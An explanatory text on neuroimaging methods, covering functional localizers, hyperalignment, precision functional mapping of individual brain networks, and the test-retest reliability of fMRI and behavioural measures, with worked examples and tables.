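Even a fairly inaccurate localizer more than halves the number of people needed. But if the standard deviation of the patch's position were 1 mm instead of 6, a study would need 9 people with the fixed region and still need 13 with the perfect localizer. The localizer helps when the patch's position varies a lot between people relative to the size of the region.

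Real data show differences in the same direction as this example. In data that Saxe and colleagues present, the FFA responded less to faces and tended to respond more to everything else when they defined it from the group rather than in each person. Fedorenko and colleagues found that, for all 13 areas, responses to sentences and nonwords differed more in individually defined regions than in group-defined ones. Both comparisons used separate data to select the regions and to measure their responses, so circularity does not explain the gain.

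A region found in a group analysis can also be absent from most of the individual maps. *Visualising inter-subject variability in fMRI using threshold-weighted overlap maps* describes a parietal cluster that was significant in a group of 30 people, although only 4 showed activation there at a lenient threshold. Some of the other 26 may have had responses too weak to detect, but a researcher who measured everyone at those coordinates would mostly measure noise.

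### The case of Broca's area

Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is one of the classical language regions. Brain imaging studies have also linked it to music, arithmetic, working memory and the understanding of actions, which led some researchers to conclude that language relies on general-purpose machinery. Evidence from patients suggests otherwise, since brain damage can impair language while leaving other abilities largely intact.

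In 2012, Fedorenko, John Duncan and Kanwisher examined Broca's area in individuals and found that some parts respond to language but not much to other demanding tasks. The parts around them belong to the multiple-demand network, a set of regions that become more active as a wide range of tasks gets harder.

A group analysis would hide this arrangement by making the two responses appear to overlap. If the patch responded only to language and the tissue around it only to general difficulty, a fixed region at the patch's average position would have a response of 0.37 to language and 0.63 to difficulty. The region would appear to respond more to difficulty than to language, even though language tissue is more common there than anywhere else.

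*What advantages does this method have for me*, a guide from Fedorenko's laboratory (EvLab), makes the same comparison with real data. The two group regions that researchers commonly use for Broca's area show only a weak difference in response between sentences and nonwords. *Individual subject functional localization* reports that the general-purpose multiple-demand network also shows more activity when researchers define its regions in each person.

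### The 2006 dispute over localizers

In 2006, *NeuroImage* published a critique of localizers, a defence by Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, and a reply to the defence. In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues argue that localizer scans can be unnecessary and sometimes lead to biased or overly narrow conclusions. In the reply, *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, Friston and Henson (2006) accept that functions lie in different places in different people, but they object to running a separate localizer and then averaging over the region it finds. They would rather put the localizing conditions into the main experiment and analyse every voxel.

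They argue in part that using a separate localizer leaves the design incomplete. For example, participants might passively view faces and objects in the localizer, then see only faces during a memory task in the main experiment. Suppose the region's responses are 2 to faces and 1 to objects during passive viewing, and 2.5 to faces during the memory task. The task may have added 0.5 to the response to everything, or it may have strengthened the response to faces alone. Distinguishing these possibilities requires measuring the response to objects during the memory task. A full factorial design includes all four combinations of stimulus and task, so it can measure such interactions.

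Saxe and colleagues reply that extra conditions leave less scanning time for the comparisons a researcher cares about. Friston and Henson answer that the extra data still improve the estimate of the noise. Friston and Henson's objection is strongest when a region's preference depends on the task, and researchers can check whether it does. Fedorenko and colleagues got similar results from silent reading, a memory task and listening, and a 2026 paper is titled *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*.

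The two sides also disagreed about circularity. Saxe and colleagues warn that a factorial design uses the same data to find a region and to measure the effect that defined it. Friston and Henson say that nobody should test the localizing effect in this way, and that the other effects are safe. Let a and b be the noise in two conditions. If a researcher selects voxels by their sum and tests their difference, then, for independent noise,

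covariance of (a + b) and (a − b) = variance of a − variance of b

When the two conditions are equally noisy, selection does not bias the test. Friston and Henson are right about those effects, but sometimes the size of the localizing effect matters too. For example, Epstein and Kanwisher needed an unbiased measure of the response to furnished rooms to compare it with the response to empty ones.

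Critics also object that measuring one region cannot show that an effect is confined to it. Friston and Henson complain that many people now think the FFA is where the brain processes faces, although the contrast used to locate it also activates occipital and superior temporal areas. Saxe and colleagues recommend using several localizers together and adding a whole-brain analysis. In one study they cite, a body-selective region responded slightly more to body parts seen from someone else's viewpoint than from one's own. Two neighbouring regions showed no such difference, and a whole-brain analysis of the same twelve people did not detect the effect.

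Friston and Henson reply that the localizer is redundant because a whole-brain analysis in effect tests every possible region. That is true within one brain, but to combine people, a researcher still needs a rule for matching voxels across brains, and a whole-brain group analysis normally matches them by coordinates.

They also reject the claim that localizers greatly increase statistical power, calling it "nonsense". Testing 13 regions instead of 30,000 voxels relaxes the corrected significance level from about 0.0000017 to 0.0038, but a researcher can get the same benefit by restricting a voxel-based search to a small area. They are right about the correction, but the gain in the table above comes from measuring the right tissue in each person.

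Averaging over a region can also blur differences, on a smaller scale. Friston and Henson point out that the average is a fair estimate only if the whole region responds alike. Saxe and colleagues agree that researchers should test this, and note that a single voxel already averages hundreds of thousands of neurons. As evidence that the FFA is specialised for faces, they cite a study in which the pattern of activity across it distinguished faces from other things, but not bottles from shoes. But later researchers found that the FFA often consists of two separate patches, which large voxels and smoothing had merged.

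Degeneracy, in which structurally different parts produce the same function, seems to be the hardest objection to answer. If some people do a task with one region and others with another, a localizer may give both regions the same name and hide the difference. A narrow search area prevents this, but it misses people whose region lies outside it. *Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex*, a 2026 study of stroke survivors, uses large search areas because a lesion may displace language from its usual place. But a larger area gives weaker grounds for calling the tissue inside it the same region in everyone.

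Localizers are routine in research on language twenty years after Friston and Henson predicted that they would disappear. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) also apply localizers to language models in *On Emergent Social World Models*.

### Hyperalignment

A localizer matches whole regions across people, but not the individual voxels inside them. Hyperalignment, which James Haxby and colleagues introduced in 2011, matches patterns of activity across many voxels. In their main experiment, people watched the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in the scanner, so everyone saw the same thing at the same moment.

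At each moment, the activity of a person's voxels forms a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. Over the film, these points trace a path. Hyperalignment rotates each person's path (reflections are also allowed) until it lies as close as possible to a shared path. If X_i holds person i's responses, with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel, and M is the shared path, the method looks for the rotation R_i that minimises

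sum of squared differences between X_i R_i and M

The shared path, M, starts as one person's data. The researchers rotate the other people's data to fit it, average the results to get a better M, and then fit everyone's data to the new M.

For example, suppose we measure responses in two voxels in each of two people, relative to each voxel's average. A face evokes the pattern (2, 0) in Anna and (0, 2) in Ben, while a house evokes (0, 1) in Anna and (−1, 0) in Ben. Their patterns differ voxel by voxel, but rotating Ben's clockwise by 90 degrees turns (0, 2) into (2, 0) and (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which match Anna's.

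Haxby and colleagues tested the alignment by training a classifier on some people's brain patterns and using it to identify what another person was looking at. After hyperalignment, the classifier did about as well as one trained on that person's own data, and much better than it did after anatomical alignment. They worked out the rotations from the film and applied them to separate experiments with still pictures. Separate data are essential because a rotation of 1,000 voxels has 499,500 free parameters, so fitting one would make even pure noise look more alike in the data used for the fit.

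The method assumes that the same stimulus evokes corresponding activity in everyone at the same time, and that the distances between activity patterns are the same across people. A rotation preserves distances, so if two scenes evoke similar patterns in Anna and very different ones in Ben, no rotation can match Ben's patterns to Anna's. The stimuli must also be varied enough to determine the rotation, which is one reason to use a film instead of a few pictures.

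Hyperalignment uses a rotation that can combine voxels from anywhere in the search area, so matching functions need not be arranged the same way in each brain. Two people can match perfectly in the shared space even if their brain maps look nothing alike.

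## What hours of scanning in one person revealed

A localizer finds only the regions that respond to its contrast. Mapping all of a person's brain networks takes much more data, which researchers rarely collected before about 2015. With PET they couldn't, because radiation limits how often a person can be scanned, as Braga and Buckner (2017) point out in *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity*. fMRI uses no radiation, but most laboratories still scanned many people briefly. In precision functional mapping, researchers scan one person for hours, over repeated sessions, until that person's map is reliable.

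### From one man to ten people

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack was the only volunteer in the first extended attempt, and had his own brain scanned repeatedly for more than a year. Poldrack and colleagues described the project in 2015, and in the same year Timothy Laumann and colleagues used more than 14 hours of his resting scans to map his brain networks. According to Gordon and colleagues' summary of the findings, a map of one person was reliable when there was enough data. The networks in Poldrack's map closely matched the areas that became active when he did tasks, and the map contained small features missing from group-average maps.

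Scans of one man cannot show whether such features are unique to him or common to most people and lost in averaging. Gordon and colleagues therefore scanned ten adults, aged 24 to 34, for five hours each at rest and six hours each during tasks. They named the dataset the Midnight Scan Club because every session began at midnight, partly to save money.

They grouped the locations in each brain by their resting correlations and named each group after the template network it most resembled. The ten maps had the same broad outline, but several smaller pieces of networks appeared in five to seven people and not in the group average. For example, seven people had a piece of the salience network in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low on the inner surface of the frontal lobe that researchers had long considered a core part of the default network. Six had a piece of a visual network in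 the parietal lobe. Five had a piece of the cingulo-opercular network, which helps to control actions, towards the front of the frontal lobe.

In one person, Gordon and colleagues compared two neighbouring points in the ventromedial area. One was strongly correlated with the rest of the default network, while the other was uncorrelated or negatively correlated with it. In the average of all ten people, the two points had almost identical connections.

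In the movement tasks, all the sessions from one person showed distinct areas for the hand, foot and tongue. The same amount of data, made up of one session from each of the ten people, showed very few significant responses. All the data from all ten people showed strong responses, but they were so blurred that they spread into the white matter beneath the cortex.

The individual maps also agreed with evidence from outside the resting scans. In eight of the ten people, their own network borders fitted their task responses better than anyone else's borders did. The researchers also found a patch of cortex rich in myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, which probably marks a visual area that responds to motion. Its position varied between people, but it always fell inside a single network on that person's own map. Myelin measurements come from structural scans, so noise in the resting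 data could not have produced this match.

### A centre that no individual has

Gordon and colleagues also drew the networks as a graph, with a layout that pulls well-connected regions together. In the group average, the two networks in the middle were the frontoparietal network, which researchers associate with planning and flexible control, and the dorsal attention network. Earlier group studies had found the same arrangement, and some researchers took it to mean that these networks integrate information from the others.

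None of the ten individuals had this layout. In eight of them, the main association networks formed a ring with no network at its centre. In the other two, they formed something closer to a line.

Averaging across people can create a hub that no individual has. Suppose a location belongs to network A in half of people and to network B in the other half, and in each person it correlates at 0.6 with its own network and 0 with the other. In the average, it correlates at 0.3 with both, so it appears to connect them. The frontoparietal network varies in position between people more than most networks do, and Gordon and colleagues think it plausible that such mixing explains its central place in the average.

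The layout of a graph like this depends on how many connections the researcher keeps, but the ring and the line appeared at all but the most extreme settings. Some other differences may come partly from labelling. The likely motion area belonged to a visual network in seven people and to the dorsal attention network in three, but its connections looked broadly similar in all ten. When an algorithm must give every location exactly one label, a small difference in connectivity can put the same area in a different network.

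### Two default networks

Braga and Buckner scanned four people 24 times each. They used half of each person's sessions to look for patterns and the other half to test them. In the first half, they noticed that two neighbouring points in one person's left prefrontal cortex belonged to different networks. Both networks resembled the default network, and their regions lay side by side in the same parts of the brain. The other three people had the same pair of networks, with neighbouring regions in at least eight parts of the cortex.

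The two networks also differed in their connections. Network A was correlated with the parahippocampal cortex, which adjoins the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, but even more sensitive analyses found no such correlation for Network B.

To test whether the networks are distinct, Braga and Buckner used the first half of the data to choose pairs of points, one from each network, in five zones of the cortex. They then measured correlations in the second half. If the networks are distinct, the prefrontal point in Network A should correlate more strongly with the A point of each pair, relative to the B point, than the prefrontal point in Network B does. This pattern held in all 20 tests (five zones in each of four people), with p below 0.01. It was less clear in some places, and in two people the lowest points in the medial prefrontal cortex barely differed. *Parallel distributed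 networks resolved at high resolution reveal close juxtaposition*, a higher-resolution follow-up by Braga and colleagues, found the two networks side by side even within single folds of the cortex.

Braga and Buckner note that researchers had already split the major networks into smaller ones when they divided group data more finely. But the group data could not show how closely the parts interlock in each person.

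The interlocking followed a pattern. In *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals*, Du, DiNicola and colleagues (2024) developed an automatic mapping method on two people with 31 sessions each, then applied it to 15 new people with 8 to 11 sessions each. In several parts of the association cortex, regions from the same five networks lay next to each other. Two of the networks responded more as working memory tasks got harder. The other three specialised in language, thinking about other people, and spatial or episodic memory. An arrangement like this, which most people have, but in slightly different places, is a conserved motif.

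### Patches and motifs in the lateral prefrontal cortex

The lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, is important for planning and reasoning, and its organisation varies between people more than that of most brain areas. Group studies often describe it as a broad, general-purpose region or as a series of gradual transitions, such as from concrete to abstract control. In *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues (2026) suspected that this smoothness came from averaging. They scanned each of ten people for about two hours at rest and six hours during tasks, then compared these individuals' maps with a map averaged across 37 other people.

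On the group-average map, the frontoparietal network covers 36% of the lateral prefrontal cortex and includes one large, continuous region. In the ten individuals, it covered 25% on average, often as several separate patches, and only one person had the large region. The two default networks took up more space in individuals than on the group-average map. Networks were also packed more tightly in individuals. Near a typical point, the researchers counted 3.4 different association networks, compared with 2.5 on the group-average map.

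Noise can also break up a map. *Functional Organization for Response Inhibition in the Right Inferior Frontal Cortex* reports an average of 612 distinct areas in individual brains and 377 at the group level, and some of the borders between them could be false. To guard against this, Ladwig and colleagues discarded implausibly small regions, checked the correlations behind the labels, and repeated the main analyses on six people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, who were scanned with a stronger magnet. In those six, the frontoparietal network covered 24% of the area on average, almost the same as in the original ten.

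Ladwig and colleagues then examined each person's map by eye for recurring arrangements. Near the front of the lateral prefrontal cortex, the group-average map has a region of the cingulo-opercular network. In all ten individuals, a small patch of the dorsal attention network lay directly beside this region, and in nine of them a small patch of the language network did too. The group-average map has neither patch. In the tenth person, the spot just in front of the cingulo-opercular region still had strong correlations with the language network, so a language patch there may have narrowly missed being labeled. Five of the six people in the second dataset had the full three-network arrangement.

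Other language patches appeared in only some people. Four of the ten had one further back, in the middle of what the group-average map labels frontoparietal territory. These patches responded to language and not to a spatial memory task, while nearby frontoparietal tissue did the opposite. In case the mapping had missed a patch in the other six people, the researchers also measured responses at matching places in their brains and found no preference for language. Two of the ten had similar out-of-place patches of a default network.

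Task scans gave broader support for the network borders mapped in each person. Understanding language activated the language network most, thinking about other people's minds activated one of the two default networks, and imagining oneself in the past or future activated the other. For all three tasks, the active areas overlapped more with the person's own networks than with the group-average networks or another person's.

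General-purpose control tasks produced a different pattern. Across eight of them, including memory tests and tests of sustained attention, Ladwig and colleagues found that activity tended to be strongest near the borders between three control networks. They suggest that networks may exchange information there. fMRI signals also spill over into neighbouring tissue, which could produce a peak at a border between two active networks. Spillover is probably not the whole explanation, though, because activity during language and the other specialised tasks was strongest away from the borders. The researchers want to repeat this part of the work with the stronger magnet.

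### A network the averages had contained all along

Textbooks show the motor cortex as a continuous map of the body from foot to face, a picture that goes back to the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's electrical stimulation of patients' brains in the 1930s. Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023) found, in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, that three other regions interrupt this map on each side of the brain, alternating with the areas for the foot, hand and mouth. These regions have thinner cortex and are strongly correlated with each other and with the cingulo-opercular network.

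Two people made many movements in the scanner, from wiggling their toes to swallowing. The newly found regions were much less selective for particular movements than the foot, hand and mouth areas, and became active together when people tensed their abdomen. In another task, the regions were more active while people planned a movement than while they made it. Sadiq and Waugh (2026), in *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, report a similar result, with activation 3.4 times greater during the cue to move than during the movement. Gordon and colleagues propose that the regions help to plan whole-body actions, and call them the somato-cognitive action network.

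All the adults with enough data had the three regions. The regions were also visible in group averages, including one of 4,000 people, once the researchers knew what to look for and kept only the strongest correlations. The motor cortex differs less between people than association areas do, which is probably why averaging did not erase the pattern. Researchers had overlooked it because it is much fainter in an average than in an individual.

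### A test of practical value: depression

Individual maps take a lot of scanner time, which raises the question of whether they are useful to patients. Depression is a good test because brain imaging has so far done little to change its treatment, as Pizzagalli (2024) acknowledges in *Toward actionable neural markers of depression risk?*. Lynch and colleagues (2024) scanned six people with depression, some as many as 62 times, and measured how much of the cortex each network covered. The salience network was about 70% larger than in people without depression, mainly because it extended into areas that usually belong to neighbouring networks.

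Buehler, Zhang and Roiser (2025), in *A commentary on frontostriatal salience network expansion in individuals in depression*, review the size of the effect. When Lynch and colleagues compared the first six patients with 37 healthy people, the two groups' averages differed by 1.99 standard deviations (Cohen's d). In three further sets of 42 to 48 patients, the difference was 0.77 to 0.84. The drop is unsurprising, since small samples that produce a striking result often exaggerate it.

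An effect size of 0.8 is large for psychiatry, but the groups still overlap a lot. If network sizes follow bell curves of equal width, a random patient has a larger salience network than a random healthy person 71% of the time. With equal numbers of patients and healthy people, the best cut-off for network size would classify about 66% of them correctly.

Pizzagalli cites a higher accuracy of 78.4% for a computer classifier. But as Buehler and colleagues note, that analysis included 144 patients and 37 healthy people. Calling everyone depressed would have been right 79.6% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the analysis corrected for the imbalance.

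The result in children is more impressive. Lynch and colleagues looked at 57 children who developed clinically significant symptoms of depression at 13 or 14. In scans taken before the symptoms appeared, their salience networks were 36% larger on average than those of 57 children who did not develop such symptoms. In the adults scanned repeatedly, the network's size did not change as their symptoms did. Both findings suggest that a larger salience network is a lasting marker of risk rather than an effect of being ill.

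It is unknown whether the larger network contributes to depression. Its size was unrelated to the severity of patients' symptoms, and Buehler and colleagues point out that the two groups of children may have differed in other ways, such as early-life stress. They also found that the salience network covered 1.27% of the cortex in healthy people in one large dataset and 1.98%, or 56% more, in healthy people in another. A cut-off chosen on one scanner might therefore misclassify most people on another.

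The expansion was also visible in some replication datasets that had only about an hour of scanning per person, and even in group-averaged data. As with the motor cortex, a few very detailed individual maps showed researchers what to look for in ordinary data.

### What is shared and what varies

Gratton and Braga, in *Dense Phenotyping of Human Brain Network Organization Using Precision fMRI* (2025), distinguish between common features that averaging obscures and real variation between people, both of which individual maps can reveal. They ask how researchers can identify what is common if every brain is unique, and which differences matter for cognition rather than reflecting chance or measurement noise.

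Counts from ten volunteers give only a rough estimate of how common a feature is in the population. For five of the features above, the table gives the range of population shares that fit the count at 95% confidence, assuming the volunteers are a random sample and their maps are correct.

| Feature | On the group-average map? | Individuals who have it | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
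| Frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks at the centre of the graph | Yes | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| One large frontoparietal region in lateral prefrontal cortex | Yes | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
| Language patch in the middle of lateral prefrontal cortex | No | 4 of 10 | 12–74% |
| Salience network piece in ventromedial prefrontal cortex | No | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| Three-network motif | No | 14 of 16 | 62–98% |

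Both features on the group-average map occur in at most a minority of people. Of the features missing from it, only the motif clearly occurs in a majority, and only when both datasets are pooled. The second dataset is the fairer test, because Ladwig and colleagues found the motif by looking through the first ten maps. Five of the six people in the second dataset had the motif, which is compatible with a true share as low as 36%. The language patch and the salience piece could each occur in most people or in a minority.

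A feature can also be shared in some respects and vary in others. People share the motif's arrangement, though its exact position varies. Only some people have the extra language patches, but wherever these patches occur, they respond to language, connect to the rest of the language network and border frontoparietal tissue. Gratton and Braga argue that general principles can emerge from fine details even when those details differ from person to person.

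Within one person, maps of two different control tasks had an average correlation of 0.58 in the lateral prefrontal cortex, while maps of the same task in two different people had a correlation of only 0.27. People differed less when Ladwig and colleagues compared activity by network instead of by location, so people seem to use much the same networks for a task and differ mainly in where those networks are.

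How this variation develops is less clear. *Precision functional mapping reveals less inter-individual variability in the child vs. adult* (Demeter, Feigelis and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 children aged 8 to 12, each with about three hours of usable data, with the adults in the Midnight Scan Club. The average correlation in connectivity was about 0.54 between two children and 0.48 between two adults, and the children were more alike than the adults in every network. The researchers propose a "starburst" model, in which brains start out similar and become less alike as people grow up.

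Children move more in the scanner and had less usable data. Both problems should have made the children look less alike, so neither explains why they looked more alike than the adults. Three adults scanned with the same equipment and settings as the children also differed from each other more than the children did. But Demeter and colleagues compared different people at different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up.

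Rai, Godfrey and colleagues (2026), in *Individualized Network Topography in Pre-adolescent Children and Adults Using Naturalistic Precision fMRI*, got a different answer from 24 parent-child pairs, with children aged 6 to 8. They compared the 10 children and 22 adults who moved least, and found no overall difference in how much people's network maps overlapped with those of others in their age group. Adults were more alike in three networks and children in one, the salience network.

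The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Demeter and colleagues compared the strength of connections in people at rest, while Rai and colleagues compared which parts of the brain each network covered in people watching videos. Connection strengths could become more individual with age while network borders stay much the same. Still, testing the starburst model requires studies that follow the same children for years.

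### Averages as priors and atlases

Few individual-specific maps come entirely from one person's data. Gordon and colleagues used group templates to name the networks in the Midnight Scan Club, and Ladwig and colleagues did the same with a 17-network group map. Du and colleagues built group information into the estimate itself as a prior, an expectation about a new person that the person's data can revise.

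A simplified example shows what a prior does. Suppose that at some location 80% of people have the frontoparietal network and 20% have the language network. A short scan of a new person favours language by 2 to 1. The probability that this person has the language network there is

(0.2 × 2) ÷ (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 33%

so the best guess is still frontoparietal. If a long scan favours language by 20 to 1, the probability rises to 83%. A prior makes short scans more accurate for most people, but it can erase the unusual features that make a person's map worth having. Ladwig and colleagues therefore repeated their main analyses with a different group map and got similar results.

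Researchers can also map each person's networks first and then average the maps. In *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities*, Hermosillo, Moore and colleagues (2024) collected 53,273 individual maps from more than 9,900 people, using several methods to map the same person. From such maps they built probabilistic atlases, which give the share of people who have each network at each location. These atlases still show a network at a location where only a minority of people have it.

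With a large enough sample, short scans can produce a reproducible brain atlas. Hermosillo and colleagues made separate atlases from two groups of about 3,000 children, using only 10 minutes of data per child, and the two maps of the frontoparietal network had a correlation of 0.9996. Links between brain connectivity and executive function were also more reproducible when measured in areas where most people have the same network than in areas from a group-average map. The researchers suggest that doctors could use the atlas to choose a target for brain stimulation when a patient hasn't had a long scan.

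A probabilistic atlas treats each location separately. If the patches of a motif shift together from person to person, the atlas will give each patch a low probability over a wide area and will not show that the patches lie side by side in nearly everyone. Researchers can see this only by comparing whole individual maps.

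## Telling a real individual difference from noise

Two people's brain maps always differ, but so do two maps of the same person, because every scan contains noise. When Gordon and colleagues found a piece of the salience network in seven of ten volunteers, the other three may have lacked it, or their scans may have missed it. Researchers can find out by scanning the same people again, because a real difference should reappear, while one caused by noise usually won't.

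### Reliability and its formulas

Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement of the same individual gives the same result. Researchers usually express it as the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of all the variation in a set of scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, write it as

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

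Variance between sessions comes from shifts that affect everyone, such as getting faster with practice. Error variance comes from scores that rise for some people and fall for others. If each person gets the same score both times, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1. If the second set of scores is unrelated to the first, the ICC is about 0. By a common convention, values below 0.4 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent.

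A measure's ICC depends on the group of people tested. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the example of university students, who differ less from one another than people of their age in general. A test with the same amount of noise therefore has a lower ICC among students.

Repeating a measurement and averaging the results makes it more reliable. If one session has reliability R, the average of k sessions has reliability

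R_k = k × R ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × R]

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over several sessions. It works because averaging k sessions divides the error variance by k and leaves the variance between people unchanged. Suppose one session has a reliability of 0.4, so that 40% of the variance lies between people and 60% is error. Averaging six sessions cuts the error from 0.6 to 0.1, and the reliability rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Reaching 0.9 would take 14 sessions, more than twice as many. The formula assumes that errors are independent. If someone dozes off in every session, the same error recurs each time and averaging does not remove it.

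Low reliability weakens any correlation between two measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose a brain measure with a reliability of 0.4 has a true correlation of 0.3 with a behavioural test whose reliability is 0.8. The observed correlation will be about 0.3 × √0.32 = 0.17. A researcher needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but about 270 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.17.

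Researchers can also rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation. Hedge and colleagues did this for two tests of the ability to hold back a response, and the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.90. A corrected correlation is only a rough guide, since it combines the errors of three estimates.

Noise also shrinks differences between groups, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out, contrary to several earlier papers. It widens the spread within each group, so Cohen's d is multiplied by √R, where R is the measure's reliability. With a reliability of 0.4, a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations between patients and healthy people would be measured as about 0.51.

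### How much scanning a reliable map takes

Gordon and colleagues tested how much data they needed by comparing random portions of each person's resting scans with a separate 70 minutes from the same person. They first discarded moments when the person moved, then repeated the comparison 1,000 times for each amount of data. With less than 10 minutes, about as much as a typical study keeps, all the measures were fairly unreliable. Beyond that, the amount needed depended on the measure.

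| Measure | Data needed | Agreement with the separate 70 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity between all pairs of regions | 30 minutes | Correlation above 0.85 |
| Which network each region belongs to | 90 minutes | Dice coefficient above 0.75 |
| Modularity (how cleanly the brain divides into networks) | 10 minutes | Within 3% |
| Global efficiency (how short the routes through the graph are) | 90 minutes | Within 3% |
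| Participation coefficient (how widely a region's connections spread) | Never reliable in most people | Correlation of 0.5 to 0.65 at best |

These figures exclude one of the ten volunteers, who repeatedly reported falling asleep and whose data were much less reliable than the others'. The thirty-minute figure therefore applies to people who stay awake.

Researchers use the participation coefficient to identify hubs, regions that link several networks. To calculate it, they take the share of a region's connections that goes to each network, square each share, and subtract the sum of the squares from 1. A region with all its connections in one network scores 0, and one that divides them equally between two networks scores 0.5. Because the coefficient has low reliability, a list of the hubs in one person's brain deserves some suspicion even when the network map is good.

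Scans with less than 20 minutes of data also biased some measures, making global efficiency too high and modularity too low. Noise probably caused this by adding random links to the graph, which create shortcuts and weaken the divisions between networks. Scanning more people does not remove this bias, just as it does not remove blurring. The bias could also distort a comparison of patients with healthy people if the patients moved more and so had less usable data.

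A measure can be precise and still fail to distinguish people. Estimates of modularity became stable after 10 minutes of scanning, but Gordon and colleagues found no significant differences between the ten volunteers when they compared it across sessions. Global efficiency took much longer to measure well, but it differed between people. It was lowest in the two volunteers whose association networks formed a line rather than a ring, which is some evidence that their unusual layout was real.

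The correlation of 0.85 for connectivity has a similar limitation. It compares two whole tables of connections from the same person, and much of that table looks the same in everybody. Ranking people by the strength of one connection is much harder. *The YOUth cohort study* cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which the average reliability of a single connection was 0.29.

### Tasks that work in groups but rank people poorly

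Task scans are less reliable, according to *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020). Its meta-analysis covered 90 experiments. In the 77 that reported all their ICCs, the average ICC for the strength of activation in a chosen brain region was 0.397. The other 13 reported only the ICCs that passed some cut-off, and their average was 0.705, which is higher because of another case of double dipping.

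Elliott and colleagues then analysed two newer datasets, in which 45 people and 20 people had repeated a set of tasks two to five months apart on average. All 11 tasks activated their target regions strongly at the group level, but the ICCs in those regions were low, ranging from 0.067 to 0.485. The samples were too small to rank the tasks reliably. With 20 people, an ICC of 0.3 is compatible with anything from below zero to about 0.65. The average thickness of the cortex, measured in the same people, had an ICC of about 0.95, so the scanners did not cause the low reliability.

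Part of the problem is the subtraction at the heart of a task contrast. Suppose two conditions each have reliability R, vary equally between people, and correlate with each other at r. The reliability of the difference between them is then

(R − r) ÷ (1 − r)

If measurements in two conditions each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.7 across people, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.33. Subtracting one from the other removes the stable traits that affect both conditions, such as a generally strong blood flow response, but keeps the noise from both.

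Hedge and colleagues found the same problem in behavioural tests. They gave students seven well-known tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one, the flanker task, people indicate the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it, and they respond more slowly when those arrows point the other way. In the first group of students, reaction times in the two conditions had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, but each person's difference between the two had a reliability of only 0.40. In another task, people see a large letter made of small letters and, on average, respond faster to the large one. This average effect was about the same size every time, but the ICC for individuals' effects was 0.

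Hedge and colleagues call this the reliability paradox. Psychologists have favoured tasks that almost always produce an effect, which is easiest when everyone responds about equally. Variation between people is in the numerator of the ICC but in the denominator of the t statistic, so more variation raises the ICC and lowers the t statistic. The table shows this for three imaginary tasks, each with an average effect of 50 milliseconds in 25 people.

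| Task | Standard deviation between people | Standard deviation of the noise | ICC | Group t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 ms | 20 ms | 0.2 | 11.2 |
| B | 40 ms | 20 ms | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| C | 20 ms | 10 ms | 0.8 | 11.2 |

Task A has twice the t statistic of task B but is nearly useless for comparing individuals, while task C is good for both purposes. Krajcsi explains that reliability depends on the ratio of individual differences to noise, that the power of a group test depends on their sum, and that neither predicts the other. A strong group effect is therefore no evidence that a task measures individuals well or badly. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, modified decision-conflict tasks gave reliable estimates of individual differences in under 100 trials each, so the reliability paradox is at least partly due to task design.

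These results do not undermine functional localizers, which mainly need the location of a response to be stable. Elliott and colleagues tested whether people who respond strongly in one session also respond strongly in the next, and excluded studies of whether a person's spatial pattern of activity stays stable. Two people could swap places in a ranking of response strength from one month to the next while each person's language region stayed in place.

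Location can also make a misleading score reliable. Elliott and colleagues measured activation either in anatomical regions or in small spheres around the group's peak. Someone whose responsive tissue lies outside the sphere will get a low score every time, but that score will reflect where the tissue is rather than how strongly it responds.

### What varies between people, tasks and days

A real difference between two scans can also be temporary. People may be sleepy one day and alert the next, or doing different things in the scanner. In *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors*, Gratton, Laumann and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each factor matters in nine members of the Midnight Scan Club. Each person had ten sessions, each with a resting scan and four tasks. For each person and task, the researchers computed correlations among 333 regions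 separately in each half of the sessions, then measured how similar the resulting network maps were.

The table shows the researchers' results converted to ordinary correlations. The last column shows how much of the total similarity each kind of match adds, on the scale the researchers used.

| Two network maps from | Average correlation | What the match adds | Share of total similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
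| Different people, tasks and sessions | 0.51 | Features common to everyone | 39% |
| Different people doing the same task | 0.54 | General effects of the task | 3% |
| The same person doing different tasks | 0.79 | Lasting features of that person | 36% |
| The same person in the same sessions | 0.81 | That person's state on those days | 3% |
| The same person doing the same task | 0.87 | That person's own response to the task | 18% |

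Features shared across people and features particular to each person affect brain connectivity about equally, and both affect it far more than the task or the day. The effects of a task also differed greatly between people. Even for simple tasks like moving a hand, only a small part of the change in connectivity was the same in everyone. Gratton and colleagues suggest that people may use different strategies.

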